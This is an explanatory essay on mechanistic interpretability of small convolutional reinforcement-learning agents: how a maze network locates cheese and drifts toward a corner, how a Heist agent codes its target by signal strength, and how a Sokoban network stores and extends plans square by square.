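When the team first described these results online, they called channel 55 part of the network's cheese-seeking motivation. A reader objected that the channel could just as well encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, a competent agent should first update that belief, and its desire for cheese can stay the same. On this view, the edit to channel 55 gave the network false information about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

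One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place (the cheese's location, if there is cheese). Channel 55 belongs to that part, so changing the channel changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. The team also chose the label because different cheese channels seemed to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions, which a neutral record of the cheese's position would not explain.

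The reader accepted that motivations are built from simpler parts but saw a practical difference between editing an agent's beliefs and editing its goals. Suppose a much more capable agent is sorting balls into baskets. Someone who can edit only its beliefs about where things are would struggle to make it put the red balls in the blue basket, because a capable planner might respond to false information in many ways. Editing the part that determines its goal could work much more reliably. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not give this kind of control over advanced systems, and said he was more interested in how training produces such circuits.

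Most of the evidence from the maze network fits the reader's interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. Each successful edit changed where the target seemed to be, or whether there seemed to be one, and no edit to the cheese channels gave the network a new kind of target. Channel 55 counts as a goal representation, but it has only been shown to carry the target's location.

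There is also evidence that the decision to move comes later in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a follow-up study of the same network, examined its last convolutional layer. The sum of the activations in channel 121 tends to be high when the path to the cheese leads up, and the sum in channel 73 tends to be high when it leads right. High values in these channels appear only around the mouse. So somewhere between the two layers, the network turns information about a distant object into a signal at the mouse's position that favors moving in one direction.

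The study also placed the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes and intervened on channel 121, which raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The intervention acted later in the network than the cheese channels and left them unchanged. The network had therefore probably located the cheese in at least some of the additional mazes, but a stronger influence had sent the mouse elsewhere. Some of the increase could also have come from the mouse wandering more and finding the cheese by luck.

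Another reader of the original results suggested finding where that change happens by subtracting the cheese vector at one layer after another. As long as the network is processing what is in the picture, the subtraction should make the mouse ignore the cheese. The first layer where the subtraction fails to do this would be where the network has begun to plan its moves. The test would separate perception from planning, but a network could plan a route to the cheese without having any distinct representation of why it is going there.

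*High-level interpretability* describes probes trained on networks from the same family to locate different objects in the maze. In the middle and later layers, probes on a cheese-seeking network located the cheese better than probes on a corner-seeking or untrained one. When the researchers added a red gem to the mazes, probes on the cheese-seeking network located the gem only about as well as probes on the untrained one. So the network represents what is useful for its task rather than everything in the maze equally, as one would expect of a motivation.

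We would also expect this from a network that had only learned to perceive useful things. Gems were irrelevant to its reward, so training did not reinforce detecting them. The researchers acknowledge that their approach cannot yet distinguish an objective from other information the network uses to choose actions.

The mazes that Brown and Young designed would make a somewhat better comparison. Some contain a distractor, a second object that differs from the target in colour and shape and has no effect on the reward. The agent sees it throughout training. If a channel marked both objects equally, it would record where objects are. But if it marked only the target, the distractor would raise the same difficulty as the gem, because an agent can do well without registering where the distractor is.

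The test requires an object whose location always matters but which the agent should not always approach. In the original maze network's training, reaching the cheese was always rewarded, so nothing pushed the network to represent the cheese's location separately from the decision to go there. There may be no definite answer to whether this network's channels encode a belief about where the cheese is or a motivation to reach it.

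Researchers could test that case by training a new network on mazes where the mouse should fetch the cheese if the walls are blue and keep away from it if they are red. The mazes would need loops, so that the mouse could reach an exit by more than one route. To do well, the network would have to locate the cheese whatever the colour of the walls. The researchers could then look for a channel like channel 55 and, in a red-walled maze, write a strong activation into it at the position of an empty square. The mouse should take a detour around that square if the channel encodes where the cheese is, and walk straight to it if the channel encodes where to go.

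## The same network's pull toward the corner, which no object marks

The maze network often sends the mouse to the top right corner instead of the cheese, although the picture shows nothing there for a filter to detect. The same layers and weights produce both goals, which makes them useful to compare. Researchers found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and seeing which spots of activation followed it. They can't move the corner that way, and Mini and colleagues report no channel that marks it. The evidence about the corner comes from the mouse's choices and from cruder edits.

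### Predicting which way the mouse turns

The paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a decision square, so the mouse's move there shows which goal it has selected. Mini and colleagues tried to predict from the maze's layout alone whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing "yes" was right in 71.4% of their 5,239 mazes.

The researchers used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. They started with eleven features, mostly distances between landmarks, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the corridors. Many of these distances rise and fall together, which makes the individual weights unreliable, so they kept only the three features whose weights had the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. These three predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing.

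| Feature left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Straight line from cheese to top right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

All three weights were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further away by any of these measures. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. In one maze, the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another, it ignored cheese that was only two squares off its route but further from the corner.

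The last row of the table is the most surprising, because straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the regression accounted for the number of steps. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so an agent that maximizes reward should respond to the number of steps. If the discount were 1% per step, cheese 20 steps away would be worth 8.2 of its 10 points, whether it was across the maze or just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of cheese is *perceptually activated*, meaning that seeing cheese nearby in the picture helps trigger it.

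The architecture makes this plausible, because each layer of a convolutional network spreads information a little further across the picture, and walls don't block it. Training may also have contributed. The mouse earned its rewards in the top right of the maze, and the cheese was usually close by when the mouse had to choose a path, so its pursuit of cheese may still depend on those conditions.

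Still, the evidence for the straight-line effect is weak. When the researchers repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They also fitted the three weights to 13 networks with different training regions, using about 550 mazes for each. The other two weights were negative every time, but the straight-line weight was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. Straight-line distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, so it may partly stand in for an effect of steps that the regression doesn't capture. The effect of steps is better established, because the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese when the researchers lengthened the path without changing the straight-line distances.

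"Cheese or corner" is also a simplification. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither and ends up in a dead end below the corner.

### A vector that attracts but does not repel

In 2023, Turner, who supervised the maze study, found a way to strengthen the pull toward the corner. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right if it could get close to the actual corner of the picture. In many mazes it can't, because walls fill the space between the maze and that corner. Turner made a second version of such a maze with a corridor leading all the way to the corner. The cheese and the mouse's starting square stayed the same. The *top-right vector* is the difference between the two:

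top-right vector = A(maze with corridor, start) − A(original maze, start)

As with the cheese vector, A stands for the activations at the layer with the cheese channels. Turner then added the vector at every step in the original maze. In several mazes where the mouse had been stopping short, it now reached the top right. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector made the mouse more likely to take the path to the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding the full vector had a strong one, and adding twenty times the vector sent the mouse down or left almost everywhere.

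Turner had no explanation for the lopsided result. One reader suggested that the vector changes how the network represents the maze rather than which goal it pursues. If the network favours squares further up and to the right, adding the vector would make it respond as if there were an open path to the corner.

Convolution supports this reading. The two pictures differ only in the corridor, so the vector must be zero more than about 22 pixels from it, just as the cheese vector is zero far from the cheese. The corridor vector therefore can't encode a drive that applies throughout the maze.

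This reading would also explain why subtracting the top-right vector fails. The original maze has no corridor to the corner, so there is no sign of one to remove. Subtraction does work with the cheese vector, because the maze contains cheese to hide. This account is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by subtracting the top-right vector in the maze that has the corridor. If it is right, the mouse should lose its extra attraction to the corner at other squares as well as the starting one.

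Other results fit the idea that each vector acts on one part of the map. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two edits did not disrupt each other. A top-right vector from one large maze often worked in another. One from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze, possibly because the corridor out of a small maze starts near the middle of the picture.

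Turner found that the vector depends on whether the mouse can reach an open square in the corner, not only on whether there is one.

### The last layer gives directions

The follow-up study found direction signals in the last convolutional layer by comparing two mazes that differed by one wall. The wall determined whether the path to the cheese started up or right. Channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 when the path started up and 1.9 when it started right. Other channels in this layer seem to stand for left, down or a combination such as "up or left".

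To find out where these directions lead, the researchers then collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and the total in channel 73, the "right" channel, was above 30.

| What happened | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse went right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse went right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse did not go right | 2% | 2% |

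A high total sent the mouse right 98% of the time in both groups. But going right nearly always led toward the cheese in the first group, and usually toward the corner in the second. Channel 121 showed the same pattern for "up". The final layers therefore seem to use these signals the same way in both groups, and the misgeneralization is already present in the signals they receive. It could originate in any earlier layer. The size of the contrast is uncertain, because decision squares in the first group tend to be closer to both targets and the study didn't control for this.

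Someone looking at these channels can often tell where the mouse will go next, but not which goal it is pursuing, since the same signal can lead to either. The network may not have a separate step for selecting a goal. The study's hypothesis is that many components each make a move more likely, some along the path to the cheese and some along the path to the corner, and that the final layers add up these effects. When the researcher set 16 important channels to zero in one maze, the mouse's behaviour changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese, so the information is evidently spread over more than those 16 channels.

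### A place or a direction

A fixed preference for going up and right can't fully explain the network's pull toward the top right corner, although it would often bring the mouse near it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the same network in a maze without cheese, where it gave "up" a probability of over 80%. They then built a maze in which the mouse could go up, but the way to the corner was to the left. The network chose left with a probability of 96%.

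Trim and Grayston also used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the picture that most influence the network's output. In one maze, the map highlighted the area around the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it towards the corner. They then tested whether the corner might be a subgoal, a place the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse that starts in the corner should head for the cheese. When they placed it there, the probability of moving towards the cheese was below 10%, which counts against the subgoal explanation. However, each of these tests used a single maze, and a saliency map doesn't show whether a highlighted object attracts or repels the mouse.

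### Preferences inferred from choices

The pull toward the corner may be left over from early training. The last-layer study speculates that the network first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and that training ended before the first habit had disappeared. Experiments by Brown and Young make this more plausible, though they did not look inside their agents.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object the agent reached first. Their model of these choices uses ten *latent variables*, one for each colour and shape. They calculate these variables by simulating an agent's training history, not by measuring activations, and choose the simulation's settings to match the agents' observed behaviour.

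In the model, an object's value is roughly the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and an agent first learns to fetch a red cross. If both features gain equally, "red" and "cross" each end up at 2. If the goal in the second stage is a red ring, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" to 1. Without the first stage, "ring" would have reached 2. In the real agents too, a feature that already had value inhibited learning about a new one.

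Something similar could have happened in the maze network. If going to the corner already earned most of the reward, training would have done less to strengthen the pursuit of cheese. But the comparison is loose, because the goals in Brown and Young's mazes were always visible objects in random places. Their model has no variable for a location such as the top right corner.

### How a convolutional network could locate a corner

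A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it needs some clue to tell one part of the picture from another. One possible clue is the padding around each layer's input. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) notes that networks can use position information despite pooling.

The maze network is deep enough for the padding at the picture's border to affect every activation. At the layer with the cheese channels, the padding can affect activations near a corner but not those at the centre of the picture. By the first convolution of the third block, it can affect all of them. Whether the network uses the padding is conjecture.

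The maze's outline could be another clue. When Trim and Grayston grouped the activation patterns in the first layer, the maze's outer edges and corners formed separate groups from the walls and corners inside. They caution that this may just be an artifact of convolution.

The dense layer after flattening could also contribute to the pull toward the corner, since it treats each position separately. But it can't be the only source, because the direction channels come before it and already point along the path to the corner. The reachable corner also changes position with the size of the maze, so a large weight on one fixed cell would not be enough. It might be enough in Cheese in the Corner, a newer version of the task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), where all mazes are the same size and the corner is the top left.

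The network may also have no activation that encodes the corner's location. Trim and Grayston speculate that the network may discard short dead ends as it processes the maze. If it discarded every branch except the one that leads to the top right, the mouse could get there by following the remaining corridor. Mazes of different sizes could help test this, because they move the reachable corner much as researchers moved the cheese. If a probe could predict the corner's position across sizes, and editing the activations it reads sent the mouse somewhere else, the network would have a target location for the corner.

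## A network that collects keys in order and codes its target by signal strength

The maze game has only one object worth pursuing, so the maze network offers little evidence about how a convolutional network distinguishes between several targets. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, working with Jonathan Shock, studied a network that plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which the targets are three keys and a gem. The researchers found channels that respond to all four objects at different strengths, rather than the separate set of channels for each target that one might expect from the cheese channels.

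### Four targets in a fixed order

A full Heist level is a maze with three coloured locks. The agent has to collect the blue key to open the blue lock, then do the same with green and red before it can reach the gem. Easier levels have fewer locks or none. The picture often contains several objects the agent will need, but only one it can usefully fetch now.

The network is a smaller version of IMPALA, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, followed by three dense layers. Its design follows one from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which examined an agent trained on CoinRun. The Cape Town researchers trained their agent for about 800 million steps with proximal policy optimization, the method also used to train the maze network. The small network could not learn the game from the usual few hundred levels, so they gave it an unlimited supply of new ones. The trained agent's average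 reward was 9.99 out of 10.

In an ordinary level, the locks determine the order, so the agent has no real choice of target. To give it one, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms, and varied which object was in which arm. The keys are useless there, and the quickest way to finish is to walk straight to the gem. The agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time, because it had learned the order as a habit.

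### The same channels at different strengths

The researchers tested how the network tells the objects apart by putting the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze and letting it walk to an object at the end of one arm. At every step they made four versions of the picture that differed only in whether that object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They ran the network on all four and averaged each channel over its whole grid.

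The channels that varied most between objects were active in all four versions, at a different level for each. If the network had a dedicated channel for each object, a different channel should have become active in each version. The network instead uses *coding by magnitude*, in which the strength of a shared signal identifies the object.

The researchers also compared how each channel's average rose and fell during the walk. The curves for different objects had a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. They take this as a sign that the network processes all four objects in much the same way.

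The correlations are weaker evidence for sharing than they look. Suppose a channel averages 2, 3 and 5 over three steps when the object is the gem, and 4, 5 and 7 when it is the blue key. The correlation is 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference. But a channel that detects only the blue key could produce the same numbers, averaging 2, 3 and 5 for every other object. The walls and the agent's route are identical in all four versions, so the curves should resemble each other whether the channel is shared or dedicated to one object. Better evidence for sharing is that the four objects produce four separate levels, which the researchers show for the channels with the largest differences.

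A convolutional layer can easily produce such levels. For example, a filter might multiply a pixel's red, green and blue brightness by 1, 2 and 3. A pure red key would then give a value of 1, a green key 2 and a blue key 3, all in the same channel and at the key's position. Someone looking at this channel could see where the key was, but would need to know the scale to tell which key it was.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

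If signal strength identifies the target, changing it everywhere might change the target. The researchers returned to the cross maze and added a constant to every activation in a layer, trying many values. The table lists some of the peaks they found.

| Layer | Constant added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
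| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

The agent still walked competently to a different object at less extreme constants, but at the most extreme ones it more often collected nothing. The researchers had also tried adding and subtracting vectors for particular objects, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, but this gave them much less control over the agent.

A constant contains no information about where anything is. If the next layer convolves the edited activations directly, its output becomes

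Σ w(y) (f(x + y) + c) = g(x) + c Σ w(y)

where f is the original activation, w the filter, c the constant and g the output without the edit. Away from the padded border, every position changes by the same amount. (If the values pass through a ReLU first, the constant instead changes which of them survive it.) Since the objects also changed arms between trials, an agent that switches to the green key must still be getting the key's location from its own activations. So the edit changes goal selection and leaves target location largely intact. None of the edits to the cheese channels did that.

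It is harder to explain why a particular constant leads to a particular key. Steering the agent to the red key takes a negative constant in conv4a but a positive one in conv2a. The gem is easiest to reach from the first layer, conv1a, where the best constant sent the agent to it 50% of the time, compared with 3% in conv4a. The researchers suggest that an edit this early can bypass the learned order. They could not predict which values would work and had to search for them, so the peaks in the table are probably somewhat inflated.

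The agent also has very little to do in the cross maze once it has switched target, because every object is just down a corridor. *Searching for Goals*, a study of another small agent in a toy open-ended environment, concludes that its agent had partly retargetable reflexes but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. The constants in Heist might likewise be switching a reflex. A maze with the green key behind several forks would be a harder test.

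### Negative values where something remains to be done

The researchers found an explanation for the constants by following the channels through whole games. In the channels that varied most, the average jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, it rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 by the end.

When channel 18 is plotted as an image, strongly negative regions follow the corridors to places the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise to almost zero. The researchers call this *spatial gating*. It would explain why a positive constant moves the agent on to the green key, because raising all the values makes the layer look as it normally would later in the game, when the blue key is gone. By the same logic, a negative constant should make the layer look as it would earlier in the game and keep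 the agent on the blue key, but it sends the agent to the red key instead. The researchers suspect some kind of wraparound but don't have an explanation.

In a test of the idea, setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze made the agent go to the fourth arm in 100% of trials, even though the corridors were still open. When the objects were shuffled, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whichever objects were in them. Removing channels from the edit one at a time showed that zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm every time. Leaving out one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

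This is the strongest causal result in the study, partly because these channels are normally near zero in a region once the agent has finished there. But the edit removes positive activations as well as negative ones, so it could work by hiding what is in the arm, much as subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese. If a ReLU directly follows the layer, −12.6 and 0 both become 0, so only the loss of positive values could have mattered. Zeroing only the negative activations would separate the two explanations.

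The researchers also describe the negative values as suppressing targets that the agent should pursue later, which fits badly with their own test. If negative values held the agent back from a region, setting them to zero should have let it go there, but it stayed away. The results fit better with a map in which negative values mark places where something is left to do.

Such a map could not determine the target by itself, because the regions around the blue, green and red keys are all unfinished at the start of a game. Differences in signal strength between objects could put blue first, but nobody has shown how the network combines them with the map. Some of the jumps also need no special mechanism. A key disappears from the maze when the agent collects it, so any channel that responds to keys will change.

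### A target that a probe can read and a channel does not show

The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things from each layer: which object was the current target and which direction to move in.

| Layer | Direction | Target identity |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
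| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

A linear probe can identify the target almost perfectly, even though no channel stands for it, by combining shared channels whose levels depend on more than the object. In an invented example with two channels, the green key counts as 2 and the red key as 3. Channel *a* is twice the key's number plus an amount that depends on where the agent is, and channel *b* is the key's number plus that same amount. If *a* is 7, the object could be the red key with 1 added for the agent's position, or the green key with 3 added. Channel *b* is also ambiguous by itself. But *a* − *b* always equals the key's number, because the amount added for position cancels out. A linear probe can learn this subtraction from examples, while a person looking at pictures of the two channels would probably miss it.

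The researchers interpret the table as showing two stages. The convolutional layers work out which object to pursue, and the dense layers turn this into a movement. Target identity becomes less readable after conv3a, which supports this, but direction is almost as readable in conv3a as in fc2, so the second stage is less distinct. The chance-level scores in conv1a and fc3 are puzzling. In conv1a, five single channels detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five detected the red key and three detected the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer could give those channels large weights and ignore the rest, so its score of 20% probably reflects difficulty training the probe rather than missing information. Something similar may have happened in fc3, since an agent that wins nearly every game must still have information about its next move in that layer.

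The 99.3% score also doesn't show that the layer represents the agent's choice of target, because a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting which keys are left in the maze. During ordinary play, the target is the blue key if it is there, and the red key if only that one is left. The cross maze could help here, because all four objects are present at the start and the agent occasionally goes for something other than the blue key. A probe that predicted those exceptions would be detecting the agent's choice.

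The researchers used sparse autoencoders to test whether the channels only appear to code by magnitude because each one mixes several cleaner features, as under superposition. They trained five autoencoders each for conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the agent ran on the reconstructed activations, it achieved 102% and 99.6% of its original performance. The features were no more specialized than the channels, and their levels shifted between stages of the game in the same way.

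They also set single channels, and then single features, to a range of values at one place in a maze with all four objects. Changing the value of a single channel or feature could send the agent to a different object. Most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the results are better evidence of how later layers respond to extreme inputs than of what happens in ordinary play.

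The autoencoder results make it less likely that the network has hidden single-object features, but the autoencoders could have missed some. Each one processed the activations at one grid position at a time, so it had no direct way to represent a pattern spread over the whole maze, such as which regions were still negative. An autoencoder is also unlikely to split a signal that varies only in strength, because one feature can represent all its levels.

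### More goals or a smaller network

All these results come from one small network playing one game, mostly at a single point in its training. Spatial gating was also present at other points, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so channel 18 may have no special importance in a slightly earlier or later version of the agent.

The researchers suggest that the contrast with the maze network comes from the number of goals. This is plausible, since walking to a green key takes the same skill as walking to a blue one, and later layers can reuse the same weights if the same channels encode every target. But the Heist network is also much shallower and trained for four times as many steps on far more levels.

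Different methods may explain part of the contrast. Mini and colleagues looked for spots that followed one object around the grid. The Cape Town researchers swapped objects and averaged over the grid, which removes the location of any spot. If a channel had marked each key's location with a spot whose brightness depended on the key, the first team would have seen a location channel and the second a shared channel. The original maze had no second target, so tests there could not show whether channel 55 would also have responded to a key.

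*Understanding RL Vision* gives some reason to doubt that the number of goals is the whole explanation. CoinRun rewards only the coin, yet the agent's object-detecting features emerged after the researchers combined channels by dimensionality reduction. A small network with one rewarded target can therefore still share channels between features, although CoinRun's enemies and obstacles also give it several kinds of object to tell apart.

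The full 15-layer network can learn Heist, so researchers could train it on Heist and the five-layer network on the cheese mazes, then examine both with the same methods. For now, the number of goals seems the more likely cause. A shortage of channels is not a convincing alternative, because four dedicated channels would fit easily among 32, and the first layer of the small network already has separate detectors for the blue key, the red key and the gem.

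## A Sokoban network whose planned moves can be read square by square

Researchers have also studied the internals of a convolutional agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Unlike the maze network, this agent has a memory, which is a stack of grids with the same height and width as the board. The agent's future moves appear on those grids, each at the square where it will happen. These moves form a plan, but they reveal much less about the agent's goal.

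### A memory with the shape of the board

A standard Sokoban level has an 8×8 playing area with four boxes and four target squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player has to work out much of the solution before pushing any boxes.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan from rewards alone, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. Their agent, the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), builds on the LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its memory at each step:

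new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value

The gates and the candidate value are activations that the network computes from the latest observation and its own previous output. If a number in memory is 0.6, the forget gate is 0.5, the input gate is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.9, the new number is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. A third gate controls how much of the memory the layer passes on as output.

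A *ConvLSTM* stores its memory as a stack of channels, rather than the flat list used in an ordinary LSTM. It computes its gates with 3×3 filters, so what it writes at a square depends mainly on that square and its neighbours. The most-studied DRC has three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each, and before every move it makes three passes, called *ticks*, through all three layers.

The spatial memory helps the agent play. The DRC solved 99% of test levels, while a network of similar size with flat LSTMs in the same arrangement solved 74%. When Guez and colleagues made the DRC stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a flat LSTM did not show this improvement.

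Because the grid is the same size as the board, each square has its own position on the grid, unlike in the maze network. Researchers can therefore label each square with what will happen there and train a small probe to predict that label from the activations at that position. The same probe works all over the board because convolution uses the same weights everywhere.

### Two labels for every square

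In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They gave each square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". The researchers could assign the labels only after an episode ended, by checking what the agent had done.

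They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the memory. One kind used only the 32 activations at the square itself, and the other used the 3×3 patch around it. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the board instead of the memory.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (how many of the probe's "left" answers are right) with recall (how many of the true "left" squares it finds):

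F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy would be misleading here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. A probe that always answered "never" would be highly accurate, but its F1 for every direction would be zero. Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five labels gives these results:

| Probe input | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch | Box, one square | Box, 3×3 patch |
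|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.802 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| Layer 2 | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Layer 3 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.939 |
| The board itself | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.254 | 0.523 |

The larger patch adds 0.01 to 0.08 when the probe reads the memory, but about 0.25 when it reads the board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network represents what will happen at a square mostly at that square's own position.

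They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list ordered by time. They trained linear probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The plan therefore seems to be a map of arrows that gives the direction of each push but not when it happens.

### Changing the arrows

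A probe's weights for one label form a vector of 32 numbers. Adding this vector to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to read that label there. If the agent uses the same information, its route should change too.

Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 handmade levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

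In the third layer, edits to the agent's route succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to the box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The box edits were less convincing in the first layer, where they succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocked the way to a second box. Without extra thinking time, the agent made this mistake in every level. Adding an arrow that pointed the box away from the entrance, or one that led the agent into the corridor, often let the agent solve the level.

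Handmade levels with two open routes are an easy test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and edited its plans on hard levels from the standard collection. Changing the direction of a box's next push worked in 49.3% of cases on average, and seemed to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box. This best-case success rate was 82.5%.

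### Channels that need no probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) inspected each of the 2024 network's 96 output channels and could read most of the plan directly from single channels.

| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
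| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*. The short-term ones carry moves up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term ones carry later moves. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is done, and then the short-term channel carries it.

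Many of these channels are shifted by one square relative to the board, and some mark planned moves with negative values, so they need some preparation before they can be read by eye. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected the shifts before drawing the channels. Similar shifts in the network that Bush and colleagues studied might explain part of the gain from the 3×3 patch.

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers set these channels' values from the previous step to zero. This erased what the channels had carried over, but not what the network could immediately recompute from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

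Edits to the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. The margins of error overlap, so this alone is weak evidence that the channels work better. The gap is much larger for the agent's own movements, 53.2% compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the agent's moves.

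### How a path forms on a small board

The researchers also worked out from the filters how the network builds a plan. In the following invented board, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. The solution is to push the box right three times. Pushing it down into the shaft would trap it.

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# . B . . T #
# # . # # # #
# # . # # # #
# # # # # # #
```

The table shows one "right" channel along the box's row and one "down" channel from the box to the bottom of the shaft. The numbers are simplified, and in the real network the stages overlap.

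| Stage | "Right" channel, left to right | "Down" channel, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Extend | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Stop | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Prune | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 |

Filters that detect boxes and targets produce the first arrows. They mark the box's square in both the "right" and "down" channels. In the "right" channel, they also mark the square just left of the target, from which one more push would move the box onto the target.

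The network extends a planned path using filters called *plan extension kernels*. A push to the right leaves the box one square further right, where the next push can begin, so one set of filters copies activation in the "right" channel one square to the right. Another set copies it one square to the left, because a box must reach a square before it can be pushed on from there. On this board, the path from the box and the path from the target meet in the middle.

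Other filters stop the kernels from also putting arrows on the target and on the square behind the box by subtracting activation there. They also subtract it at walls, so the "down" channel becomes negative at the bottom of the shaft, where the box can't be pushed any further down.

The kernels that extend a path can also prune it by spreading negative values. The −1 at the bottom of the shaft moves back up and cancels the arrows above it, so only the path to the right remains.

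To test the pruning step, the researchers looked for moments in 512 levels when an arrow lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. They then made the negative value positive, which kept the arrow from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as settling conflicts between directions.

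Other kernels let a path turn by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight paths, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. A box often has two good routes, which can make two short-term channels active at the same square. Each channel then suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a board with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

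These clean patterns come from averaging over many kernels. Most individual kernels look messier, often because the pattern is shifted or covers an extra square or two.

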